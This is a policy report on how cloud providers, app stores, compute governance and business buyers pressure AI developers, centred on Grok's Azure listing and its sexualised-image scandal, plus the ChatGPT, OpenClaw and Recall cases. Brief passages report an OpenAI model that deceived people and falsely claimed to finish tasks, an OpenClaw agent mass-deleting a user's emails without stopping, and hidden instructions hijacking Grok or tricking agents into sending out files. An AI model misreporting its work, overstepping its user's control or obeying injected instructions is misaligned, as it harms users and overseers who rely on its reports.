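The delay postponed xAI's direct access to Microsoft's business customers. Those willing to leave Azure could buy Grok 4 from xAI for less than Azure later charged. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, gives xAI's price as $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. Azure charged 83% more, at $5.50 and $27.50, including the filter. Oracle also sold the model, but Amazon did not, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. No one has published how much business xAI lost, but the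 loss was probably limited to firms that buy their AI only through Azure.

### Later versions of Grok

Later versions of Grok did not do better in Microsoft's tests, as they should have if the delay had taught xAI that Microsoft would not sell a less safe model. Two Microsoft catalogue entries, *grok-4-20-reasoning* and *grok-4.3*, describe their models as "less safe" than the others Microsoft tested and sells directly, and warn that the safeguards customers must use "will probably not mitigate all the risks". Grok 4.20 still reached general availability.

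Argon Systems' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models* reproduces Microsoft's announcement of a newer version of Grok. The announcement contains no safety warning, but it refers readers to the model card.

| Model | Safeguards on Azure | What Microsoft reported from its tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 3 | Filter optional | Nothing in the announcement |
| Grok 4 | Filter on by default | "Less aligned" than others it sells directly |
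| Grok 4.1 Fast | Filter recommended, plus a safety prompt that customers cannot turn off | Possibly riskier than others |
| Grok 4.20 and 4.3 | Filter and safety instructions compulsory | "Less safe", with more harmful content and successful jailbreaks |
| Grok 4.6 | General controls only in the announcement | Nothing in the announcement |

Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, Microsoft tightened the conditions on its customers. Its fixed prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast resembles the one xAI already used on its own service for Grok 4 Fast. It is doubtful that the models themselves became safer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) again reports that almost no jailbreaks succeeded, but hidden malicious instructions took control of the model in 33% of tests, compared with 2% for Grok 4. If xAI ran the test the same way both times, Grok had become much easier to hijack.

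The waits also became shorter. xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, a month after its previous flagship, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Tech Dev Notes' *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) recorded that it was on Azure by 26 August. At that rate of release, another 82-day delay would have left the model two versions out of date by the time it reached Azure.

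### Making customers keep the conditions

A cloud provider that accepts a model on conditions has to make sure its customers follow them. In 2024 there was little sign that providers could do this for the rules that developers set. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared 30 developers' policies on what users may not do with a model and counted 127 different prohibitions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, while some had fewer than ten. xAI had released an early model, Grok-1, with no prohibitions.

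Clouds that sold many developers' models therefore faced many different policies. Amazon's cloud carried models from seven developers, including Amazon itself. Klyman compared which prohibitions each developer's policy mentioned, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six less than 60% of the time. To enforce all seven, Amazon would have needed a separate system for each. Klyman found little evidence that clouds and similar platforms had built such systems, even though tools for filtering requests and answers were available.

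He considered the simpler approach of having a platform write one policy strict enough to cover every developer's rules. The strictest rule on each subject would then apply to every model, so a customer could be barred from a use that the model's own developer allows.

Microsoft partly followed this approach in its later treatment of Grok, applying its own code of conduct and filter. That is easier to run than a different system for each developer, but it doesn't settle how often Microsoft checks that customers have written the safety instructions it requires. Microsoft avoids this problem with the prompt that customers cannot turn off, because it applies that prompt to every request itself.

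### The proposal to govern AI through computing power

Refusing to supply a developer with computing power would put far more pressure on it than leaving its model out of a catalogue. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and few companies can supply them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using this bottleneck to enforce the law. It compared companies that supply computing power to banks, which must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments. The proposal covers companies that rent out hardware or use their own, but not model catalogues.

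A compute provider would have four roles:

- As a securer, it would protect models from theft. In 2024 the usual defences could stop opportunists but not expert, well-funded attackers.
- As a record keeper, it would store information about who used how much computing power. Providers already collected most of this for billing.
- As a verifier, it would check customers' identities, whether they were training a large model or running one, and how much computing power they used. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably feasible for very large jobs.
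- As an enforcer, it would slow, limit or cut off a customer that broke the rules. Providers could already close an account, but they could not block one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

If the law required developers to notify the government before a very large training run, the cloud provider would ask for proof of the notice before supplying the chips. If a customer claimed to be training several small models, the provider could check the claim against the traffic between machines and the amount of computation. It would report a mismatch to the regulator, or stop the job if the law required that.

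These measurements show a model's size much better than its behaviour. A data-centre owner could have seen that OpenAI was training GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved in September 2026, but not that the model deceived people. Someone else has to test the model and decide whether it is safe. Heim and colleagues suggest that developers might need government approval to sell a model, and that the compute provider would check that they have it. Cloud providers could then stop a release without having to judge the model's safety themselves, which most of them can't do well from usage data.

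### Objections to the proposal

Compute providers hold their customers' most valuable secrets, so monitoring could endanger privacy. Heim and colleagues would rely mainly on billing data and technical measurements, and only for the few companies that use very large amounts of computing power. For more detailed checks they suggest confidential computing, which they admit still needs work. It uses special hardware to let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing the rest.

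In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) argues that the US Constitution probably allows the government to require providers to report objective figures such as the length of a training run. But forcing them to open encrypted customer data could be an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, and making them write decryption tools could be compelled speech under the First. The measurements that Heim and colleagues consider practical are therefore mostly the ones that Lu considers lawful. Neither set includes a model's capabilities, which a regulator would most want to know about.

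The proposal would also give a handful of companies power over who can build frontier AI. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because the rules would cover only providers and customers working at the largest scale. They would have the government decide when a provider may cut off a customer, let customers appeal, and subject providers to spot checks and possibly licensing. These safeguards make sense for enforcement that the law requires. But the paper also encourages clouds to write safety rules into their own terms of service, and the safeguards do much less there, because a cloud would be making the rules and applying them to its competitors.

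The most important objection for Grok is that some developers own their data centres. xAI has Colossus and Google trains Gemini on its own machines, so neither needs an outside supplier's permission. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its machines. They recognise that such a company has a strong incentive to report falsely, as do a cloud provider and a developer with close financial ties to each other. They propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, rules to keep providers independent of their customers and, if necessary, limits on the partnerships themselves. The scheme would then depend on a regulator inspecting the developer, and the cloud provider would add little.

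Developers could also split a training run among several providers or move it to a country with looser rules. Providers could detect split runs by sharing information, but preventing moves abroad would take international agreement.

### What became of the proposal

The United States began to adopt part of it and then stopped. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told compute providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and the Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024. Lu notes that the draft covered models whose abilities could help hackers, but did not explain how to determine those abilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor had already vetoed a bill that used computing power to decide which models needed extra safety checks.

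The EU's AI Act also uses computing power to identify the most advanced models, but it places the resulting duties on developers, not cloud providers. The main bills before Congress in December 2026 would have the government itself block dangerous models.

Willison reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to use all of the capacity of the Colossus data centre, so it now rents computing power from SpaceX, the company that makes Grok. Anthropic also has computing contracts with Amazon and Google, which would limit the disruption if SpaceX ever cut it off. But cutting off a direct competitor would look suspicious even if SpaceX had a sound safety reason.

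### What the clouds stand to gain

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all own stakes in developers whose models they sell. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, though later share sales may have reduced that. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5bn in Anthropic. Amazon and Google hold much larger stakes in Anthropic. All three companies also make their own models (MAI at Microsoft, Nova at Amazon and Gemini at Google).

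A cloud provider that owns a stake in a developer has a reason to list that developer's models quickly and overlook their faults. It also has a reason to obstruct the developer's rivals. Providers with competing models of their own likewise have a reason to obstruct rival developers. Fees and the wish to offer the widest choice encourage providers to list every model. Fear of embarrassment encourages caution, especially about models that the provider sells under its own licence.

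Google has an interest in moving Claude's customers to Gemini, but its stake in Anthropic partly offsets that interest. It has no comparable stake in OpenAI, so it would lose less money by refusing an OpenAI model than by refusing Claude, and outsiders would have more reason to doubt that safety was the motive.

Concern about safety and reputation explains the delay better than commercial rivalry does. Microsoft had commercial reasons to obstruct Grok, since it owned a large share of OpenAI, xAI's rival, and Musk had named it as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI. But both facts were already true in May 2025, when Microsoft hurried to list Grok 3. By August, Grok had praised Hitler and Microsoft had its own bad test results. Warren describes Microsoft's wish to be the main host for every developer's models, which probably explains why it later sold several versions of Grok that it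 considered less safe than the rest.

A harder test of Microsoft's motives would be whether it held back an OpenAI model with equally bad results. Warren reports that Microsoft usually launches OpenAI's models on Azure the day they come out, perhaps because it can test them earlier or because they do better. Customers can partly check this by comparing the safety scores Microsoft publishes for Grok and its other models. Microsoft does not state in its catalogue entries for Grok how low a model would have to score to be refused.

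## App stores and Apple's threat to remove Grok

Grok had been making huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and children, and in January 2026 Apple warned xAI that Apple might remove the app from the App Store under its published rules. xAI then changed the app, and Apple kept it. But the dates suggest that Apple caused less of the change than some reporters concluded.

### How app review works

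Apple checks each new app and each update before it reaches the store. According to Apple's developer page *App Review*, reviewers finish 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours on average. The developer has to supply a working login and keep its servers running, so a reviewer can talk to a chatbot much as a customer would. A lot of the work concerns quality rather than harm, and more than 40% of unresolved problems involve crashes, placeholder text and other signs of an unfinished app.

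Apple's *App Review Guidelines* bar pornography and anything "offensive, insensitive, upsetting", and require apps that carry users' posts to filter them, take reports and block abusers. They also make developers responsible for chatbots that run outside the app's own code, so a company can't excuse a picture by saying a remote server made it. Apple describes where it draws the line with a Supreme Court justice's phrase, "I'll know it when I see it", which leaves it plenty of room for judgement.

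If a submission breaks a rule, Apple rejects it and tells the developer which one. The developer can then change the app and resubmit it, or appeal to a review board. Rejecting an update leaves the previous version in the store, so it does not by itself stop any harm, but it prevents the developer from releasing a new version. Apple usually allows bug fixes despite other breaches, unless those breaches concern safety or the law. The next step is removal, which ends new downloads and updates, though copies already on phones keep working. Apple can also expel developers who deceive it or keep breaking the rules.

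App review is weak against changes made after an app is approved. In October 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, used test accounts registered to 13-year-olds and found 135 apps across Apple's and Google's stores that could make sexual images of people without their consent, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026). Apple replied that it bans such apps and had already removed 28 of them. It also complained of "bait-and-switch" updates, in which developers add the feature after passing review. Developers can also change a model on their own servers without going through review.

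### Why two stores have more hold than three clouds

Business customers can often find the same model on a rival cloud, but an iPhone owner who can't get Grok from Apple's store can't turn to Google's, which serves Android phones. Hardly anyone will buy a new phone to get a chatbot. Apple can therefore block downloads of an app on nearly every iPhone without any other company's help.

An app removed from Apple's and Google's stores can still reach some users. Android users can install apps from other sources. iPhone users can use rival app stores in Japan and in the EU, where the Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow them, and EU users can also download apps from a developer's website. Apple still checks these apps, but its guidelines exempt them from the rule on offensive content, the rule at issue with Grok.

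The website is a much bigger gap. Apple tells developers who dislike its rules that there is "always the open Internet", which iPhone users can reach through Apple's Safari browser. If the app is removed, someone determined to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph will probably use the website, but casual users may not bother. A developer that wants to charge millions of them therefore has good reason to stay in the store.

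Apple also has fewer tools than a cloud provider. It doesn't run Grok, so it can't put a filter around the model as Microsoft did. It can only accept the app, reject it or press xAI to change it.

### The images

Users of X can ask Grok's account there to alter pictures. In late December 2025 they began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs. Interest surged on 31 December, after Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the previous nine. It estimated that at least 41% of these, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

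The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about three million. Its count included images of men and children, and of people in swimwear or underwear as well as in sexual poses. The group based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images, of which it classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which the group scaled up to more than 23,000. Because it found only 101, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the group classified every image correctly.

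These figures cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. No one has published a count of the images people made privately in the separate Grok app, over which Apple's dispute with xAI lasted longest.

### What Apple demanded

In January three US senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem. They argued partly that the companies should be consistent, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from the Office of Senator Wyden. Both companies defend their stores in court as safer for users than direct downloads. Both had also quickly removed apps for reporting immigration raids after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

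Apple replied privately on 30 January. NBC News obtained the letter and published its contents in April. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* and 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* give the sequence:

1. Apple received complaints, saw the news coverage and found that both X and Grok broke its guidelines.
2. It contacted the teams behind both apps and demanded a plan for better moderation.
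3. xAI submitted a new version of Grok. Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough".
4. The developers submitted revised versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations and Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and asked for more changes, "or the app could be removed from the App Store".
5. After further discussions and changes, Apple approved a later version of Grok, which it considered "substantially improved".

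While Apple was rejecting these updates, iPhone owners could still download the earlier version. The rejections therefore protected nobody directly, and were useful only because Apple might remove the app if xAI didn't fix it. Even a modest chance of removal would have given xAI enough reason to filter image requests, since filtering costs it little compared with losing new iPhone customers.

Apple also had a legal reason to hesitate. X and xAI had sued it in 2025, accusing it of suppressing apps such as Grok in the App Store, and they did not move to drop the case until September 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*). Removing Grok in January 2026 would have given xAI new material for the lawsuit. Repeated written rejections under a published rule were easier to defend than removal.

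Both stores also take a share of what people spend in apps. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, cites the Tech Transparency Project's figure of $3.9bn for Apple and Google's combined revenue from apps that can make such images. She counts Grok among these apps, so much of the money presumably came from people paying for something else.

Google's actions are unknown. On 14 January, 28 organisations sent it a letter asking it to remove X and Grok, arguing that the images broke Google Play's own rules (UltraViolet, *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations*, 2026). Neither Google nor Apple had publicly answered the senators by April, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. Google may also have made private demands, since Apple's became public only through a leak. Sherman, who works for UltraViolet, wrote on 3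 December 2026 that both stores still carried Grok.

### Did Apple cause the changes?

xAI was under pressure from many sides in January 2026, although MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* called Apple "the instigator of the changes". On 2 January the French government called Grok's sexualized images "clearly illegal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). By 6 January xAI faced a backlash from governments around the world, according to Chan's *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (2026). Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. California's attorney general opened another, and some countries blocked Grok, as The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reported. Women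 whose pictures Grok had altered protested on X.

The published accounts of Apple's letter don't give dates for Apple's demands, but they show that Apple had made them all by 30 January. The dates of xAI's changes are clearer.

| Date in 2026 | Grok on X | Grok's own app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8–9 January | Only paying users can make images | Anyone can still make images free |
| 14 January | X bars edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and announces blocks on such images where they are illegal | X's announcement extends the local blocks to Grok users |
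| 22 January | Grok mostly ignores requests for bikinis | Users can still make sexual images in private |
| 30 January | Apple reports that X has largely fixed its violations | Apple reports that it has approved an improved version |

Apple probably didn't prompt the first changes. It had found both the X and Grok apps in breach, so if X had been acting mainly on Apple's orders, it would probably have restricted both. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that X put image-making behind a paywall but left the separate Grok app alone. A paywall also doesn't satisfy Apple's rule against offensive content. The blocks of 14 January depended on what was illegal in each place, which looks like a response to governments, because Apple's rule is the same in every country.

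By then, far fewer of the images on X showed people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that the share in its samples fell from about half in late December to less than 10% on 13 and 14 January. Most of the improvement had therefore come by the day X announced its stricter limits. Apple might have been applying pressure in private from the first week, but no published evidence shows that it was.

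Apple's influence on the Grok app is more plausible. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that X's restrictions did not apply to the app or the website. Eight days later, Apple told the senators that it had approved a better version. Three weeks of public outrage and government investigations had not produced that change, and Apple could take the app off sale on most iPhones.

Apple had reason to present its role favourably, because it was defending itself to senators who had accused it of inaction. It was also not the only source of pressure, since Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, kept its investigation open after the January limits, according to TechSpot. Apple probably got xAI to fix the Grok app sooner or more thoroughly than it otherwise would have, but it probably did not prompt the earlier changes on X.

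### How well the fixes held

On 19 January AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reported that users could avoid the limits on X by using Grok's website or its image and video tool, Grok Imagine. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in a campaign group's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

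The problem continued after Apple's approval. On 3 February, four days after the date of Apple's letter, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) described a test by nine reporters in which Grok still sometimes made sexualised pictures of people, even when the reporters told it that the subjects had not consented.

In April NBC News found dozens of such pictures and videos that users had posted on X over the previous month. That was far fewer than in January, and none included obvious photographs of children. But users had learned to ask for towels, sports bras or skintight superhero costumes instead of bikinis. X replied that it had extensive safeguards, including filters on requests and constant monitoring of public use.

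iDrop News argued that the flood had slowed mainly because the novelty wore off. The counts cannot settle this, because a fall in pictures could come from fewer requests or from more refusals. To separate the two, someone would have to send the same few hundred requests to each version of Grok and compare how many it refused. Apple was well placed to do that for the versions it rejected and the one it approved, but it has published no such results.

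Throughout this, iPhone owners could still open Grok's website in Safari. Apple has some influence over websites because many let people log in with an Apple account. In April Senator Jon Ossoff asked Apple how many such services it had found using its sign-on system, and what it had done about them (Office of Senator Ossoff (2026)). If Apple blocked a site from using Apple login, some users would give up, but most sites offer another way to log in.

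### The effects of secrecy

Because Apple's warning was private, xAI could give way without seeming to lose to Apple. That may have helped, since Musk's companies were suing Apple. Apple also avoided a public fight with the owner of a large social network.

But no one else could use what Apple had learned. A cloud provider deciding whether to sell Grok's image tools, or a school deciding whether to block them, would have benefited from knowing that Apple had twice found xAI's fixes inadequate. Google might have given weight to Apple's judgement if it had known. Other developers did not learn how much improvement Apple would demand from them. xAI also avoided the damage to its reputation that a public warning would have caused.

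Secrecy also distorts the evidence about app stores. If a private threat works, the app stays in the store and the public usually hears nothing, while a removal after a failed threat makes the news. The public record may omit many successful threats, as well as many that developers ignored without consequence.

### Tumblr, Parler, DeepSeek and Talkie

Apple removed the app of Tumblr, a blogging site that then allowed pornography, from its store in November 2018 after Tumblr's filters missed child sexual abuse material. Within about three weeks, Tumblr announced a ban on nearly all adult content on its website as well as in the app, a much bigger change than xAI made. Apple let the app back in that December. A store's refusal can therefore change a service's website as well as its app. But Tumblr told its users not to confuse the ban with the child-abuse problem, so Apple may only have sped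 up a decision the company already wanted to make.

Google and Apple removed Parler, a social network popular with the American right, from their app stores in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, because it did too little about posts encouraging violence. Parler returned to Apple's App Store that May with an iPhone app that hid posts its software had labelled as hate, but people could still read those posts on its website. Amazon's refusal to host Parler had a larger effect than the app stores' removals, because it took the whole service offline for about five weeks.

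The pressure on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became hugely popular in January 2025, came from privacy regulators. South Korea's regulator got the company to suspend new downloads in February, and the app returned in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy terms. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it sent users' data to China, and left the two companies to decide what to do. Neither dispute was about what the model could do, and because DeepSeek's models were open-weight, people could run them without the app.

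Apple more recently treated another chatbot differently from Grok. In November 2026 it removed Talkie, an app for conversations with invented characters, after reporters investigating sexual and abusive exchanges with children asked Apple for comment. Apple removed the app worldwide, but Google Play, where Talkie had more than 50 million downloads, still offered it that week, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026) reported that Talkie was once the biggest source of revenue for its Chinese owner, MiniMax. In early December it was too soon to tell whether MiniMax would change the app to get it back on the App Store.

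Apple may have warned MiniMax privately too, but the public record shows only that Talkie disappeared, while Grok got several chances to improve. Critics make the same complaint about ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, which Apple removed in 2025. AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026) reports that Apple defended the decision on safety grounds. iDrop News called the contrast with Grok selective enforcement, since Grok's pictures were plainly more harmful. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because Grok does much besides making pictures and xAI could filter out the harmful ones, whereas Apple objected to ICEBlock's whole purpose. Still, if a store is slower to remove famous apps, the largest developers have the least reason to fear removal.

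Apple approved both Grok and Talkie in app review. It acted after outsiders had found the harm, in response to complaints or reporters' questions.

### Which harms the rules cover

Apple's rules mostly concern what users see and what happens to their data. They cover pornography, harassment, encouragement of violence, inaccurate medical advice and the sharing of personal data with outside AI companies. A chatbot that praised Hitler or urged children to take drugs would break them.

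The safety and chatbot rules in Apple's guidelines do not cover what a model could do in expert hands, and they set no limit on its skill at hacking or at helping someone make a biological weapon. GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" cyber rating, for example, breaks none of these rules. Apple could reject an app that encourages crime, which might include a chatbot that readily wrote attack software. But a reviewer would first have to get the chatbot to write it, and would usually have less time than Astra took to break into a web browser in OpenAI's test.

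Apple's rules also do not clearly address deception by a model. They forbid hidden features and misleading advertising, which are forms of dishonesty by the developer. OpenAI found that the model version it shelved in September falsely claimed to have finished tasks, and a reviewer trying out a few requests might never notice such behavior.

Apple could write new rules, and warns developers that it may do so at any time. It could require a system card for any app built on a frontier model, and require developers to tell it whenever an approved app switches to a new model. These rules would do little about hacking, though, because people who use a model to attack computers mostly work through a developer's API or coding tools, which they can use without going through an app store.

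## Business customers and companies that build models into their products

A bank or hospital is more likely than an app store to notice that a model makes mistakes or leaks data, because it can take months to buy software and can try the model on its own work first. Apple's reviewers finish most apps within a day. But in the best-documented cases, from ChatGPT in 2023 to the agent software OpenClaw in 2026, buyers refused because they feared exposing their own confidential information. Developers mostly responded with safer terms or settings for businesses.

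### How a large organisation buys a model

A hospital might want an assistant to summarise patients' notes. Procedures vary, but a large organisation like this typically goes through five stages and can turn the model down at any of them.

| Stage | What the hospital checks | How it can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security review | Where patients' data goes, how long the supplier keeps it, whether anyone trains models on it | Reject the product before staff use it |
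| Legal review | Privacy law, liability, contract terms | Decline to sign until the supplier changes a term |
| Pilot | How well the model summarises real notes, with doctors checking its work | End the trial, or extend it until the supplier fixes a fault |
| Approval | Whether the benefits justify the cost and the remaining risk | Allow it only for some departments or tasks |
| Renewal | Incidents, price and competing products | Let the contract lapse |

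Refusing the product gets harder at each stage. If the hospital rejects it at the security review, it has lost a few weeks of staff time. By renewal, its doctors may have reorganised their day around the tool. But the hospital learns most about the model's behaviour during the pilot and in everyday use, when refusing is already harder. Security reviewers usually concentrate on data and access, so the hospital may not check whether the model falsely reports finishing a task until doctors catch it doing so.

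Some AI never goes through this process. A supplier can add an AI feature to software the hospital already owns, as Microsoft did with Recall, and staff can install free tools such as OpenClaw themselves.

### Contract terms that give a buyer leverage

A fixed-version clause lets the buyer stay on the exact model it tested until the developer retires it.

The notice a developer gives before a change determines how long a buyer has to test a replacement. Anthropic's published policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. With only 60 days' notice, a hospital that needs 90 days to repeat its pilot would have to switch before the pilot ended or go without the tool for a month.

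An audit right lets the buyer, or an expert it hires, inspect the supplier's records and controls. Audit clauses usually cover security, such as who can read the buyer's data. A buyer that also wants to see the developer's tests for deception should ask for them explicitly.

An exit clause lets the buyer leave early, recover its data and keep using the service while it moves to a replacement. It puts the most pressure on the developer. For example, a bank that would otherwise owe $12m for the last two years of its contract could leave over a safety fault, costing the developer that money.

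Few small buyers can negotiate all four terms, but in European finance the law helps them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. When these firms buy technology services for critical or important functions, their contracts must include rights to audit the supplier and to leave. A developer that wants EU banks to use its model for such work has to accept these terms, so thousands of buyers make the same demand without coordinating. However, the Act is mainly meant to keep financial firms secure and running, and gives them little reason to ask whether a model might harm anyone else.

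### The ChatGPT bans of 2023

JPMorgan restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released it, and other large banks did the same. In early May, after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, Samsung banned it and similar tools from company devices. Apple restricted ChatGPT later that month. These companies feared that their secrets would end up on OpenAI's servers or in the training data for its next model.

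OpenAI made three changes that year that addressed this fear:

- On 1 March it stopped training on data that customers sent through its API, unless they agreed to it.
- On 25 April it let ChatGPT users switch off their chat history, which also kept those chats out of training. It announced a business subscription the same day.
- On 28 August it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which did not train on customers' data and let administrators manage staff accounts.

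The bans probably had less influence than this sequence suggests. OpenAI attributed the March change to six months of feedback from API customers, which it had begun collecting before ChatGPT existed. When it introduced the new setting in April, it was trying to get ChatGPT back online in Italy, where the privacy regulator had objected to its use of personal data, so the regulator may have influenced that decision more than the banks did. OpenAI had also announced the business version before Samsung and Apple acted. A private version of ChatGPT was an obvious product to sell to companies, though the banks' restrictions may have helped persuade OpenAI to build it, and the later bans gave OpenAI a reason to hurry.

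None of these changes made the model itself safer. Business customers' data was protected by default, while ordinary users still had to find a setting to protect theirs.

### The OpenClaw bans of 2026

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that lets a language model act on a person's computer. The user chooses the model, connects it to email, files and messaging apps, and sends it instructions by chat. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It gained 250,000 stars, a sign of approval on the code-sharing site GitHub, in 60 days, according to *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (Sergey, 2026), a post for the security firm Adversa.

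Companies began to ban OpenClaw within weeks. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* reproduces much of Wired's report on the first bans. On 26 January Jason Grad, who runs a startup called Massive, told his 20 employees to keep the software off company hardware, before any of them had installed it. Three days later an employee at Valere, a software firm, mentioned OpenClaw on an internal channel, and the company's president quickly banned it. An executive at Meta told his team they could lose their jobs for putting it on their regular work laptops. By 7 February the South Korean firms Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had also banned it, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). Palazzolo reported in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies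 warned staff not to install it on office devices.

They had good reasons. Valere's chief executive, Guy Pistone, feared that the agent could reach clients' credit card details from a developer's machine. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, watched OpenClaw mass-delete her emails and could not stop it from her phone. Krebs on Security (2026) described her experience and reported a warning from the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly that badly configured installations were exposed to anyone on the internet.

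Valere replaced its ban with a trial a week later, when Pistone let his research team run OpenClaw on an old computer. The team recommended limiting who could give it orders and protecting its control panel with a password. It also warned that the agent could still be tricked, for example by an email telling it to send out copies of the user's files. Pistone gave a team 60 days to find out whether Valere could make OpenClaw secure, and said the company would otherwise drop it.

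OpenClaw's developers began improving security almost at once, though not necessarily because of the bans. In early February they started scanning add-ons for malicious code and took on O'Reilly as their lead security adviser. OpenClaw said the scans were meant to protect against attackers and did not mention business customers. Steinberger joined OpenAI the same month. He wrote on his blog that he wanted to build an agent even his mother could use, which would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely" (Fortune, 2026). Some of the safety work was therefore meant for ordinary users from the start.

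Later changes were aimed more clearly at organisations. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) described a version released at the end of August with role-based permissions, audit records and stronger sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated part of a computer. On 29 September the project announced a separate business version. In the announcement, *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) wrote that organisations wanted stronger security and governance, that most IT departments banned such agents by default, and that the project was trying to solve this problem.

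Developers rarely link a product change to refusals so directly. Lin was promoting the new version and gave no count of the bans, but he had little reason to exaggerate how many companies had rejected the old one. OpenClaw is free, so the bans reduced its users rather than its sales. Other companies, including Nvidia, were working on safer versions for businesses. Pistone had predicted in February that whoever made the software secure for companies would "have a winner", so the hope of new customers may have mattered as much as the bans.

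### Microsoft's Recall

Recall, which Microsoft announced on 20 May 2024, is a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots and uses AI to make them searchable. It isn't a frontier model, but objections to it led to unusually well-documented changes.

| Date in 2024 | What Microsoft did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 June | Made Recall optional and added encryption tied to the user's login |
| 13 June | Postponed the wide release planned for 18 June and limited the preview to volunteer testers |
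| 27 September | Announced that Recall would keep its data in a protected area of memory, that users could remove it, and that an outside firm had tested its security |
| November | Announced that Recall would be off by default on computers managed by organisations |

Microsoft made the June changes before any business customer could have used Recall and dropped it. In its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft attributed them to "a clear signal" it had heard before the release. Much of that signal came from security researchers. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft's 'Recall' Feature Will No Longer Be a Default Setting* (2024), Kevin Beaumont, one of the best known, argued that Microsoft had not done the work needed to package Recall safely. The September redesign, described in Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), built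 on the June principles. Large customers may have complained privately, but the researchers' objections are enough to explain the changes through September.

The November change looks more like a response to buyers. In June Microsoft had let IT departments switch off snapshots, and in November it made Recall stay off until they allowed it. Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, told organisations that Microsoft had heard their feedback about needing "a secure and controllable experience", according to BetaNews. Under Microsoft's current instructions for administrators, the IT department has to permit Recall and the employee then has to turn it on.

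TAMU System Cybersecurity, the security office for the Texas A&M universities, recommended disabling Recall because it could expose medical and student records. The office also noted that the universities might have to search the activity Recall stores to respond to lawsuits and public information requests.

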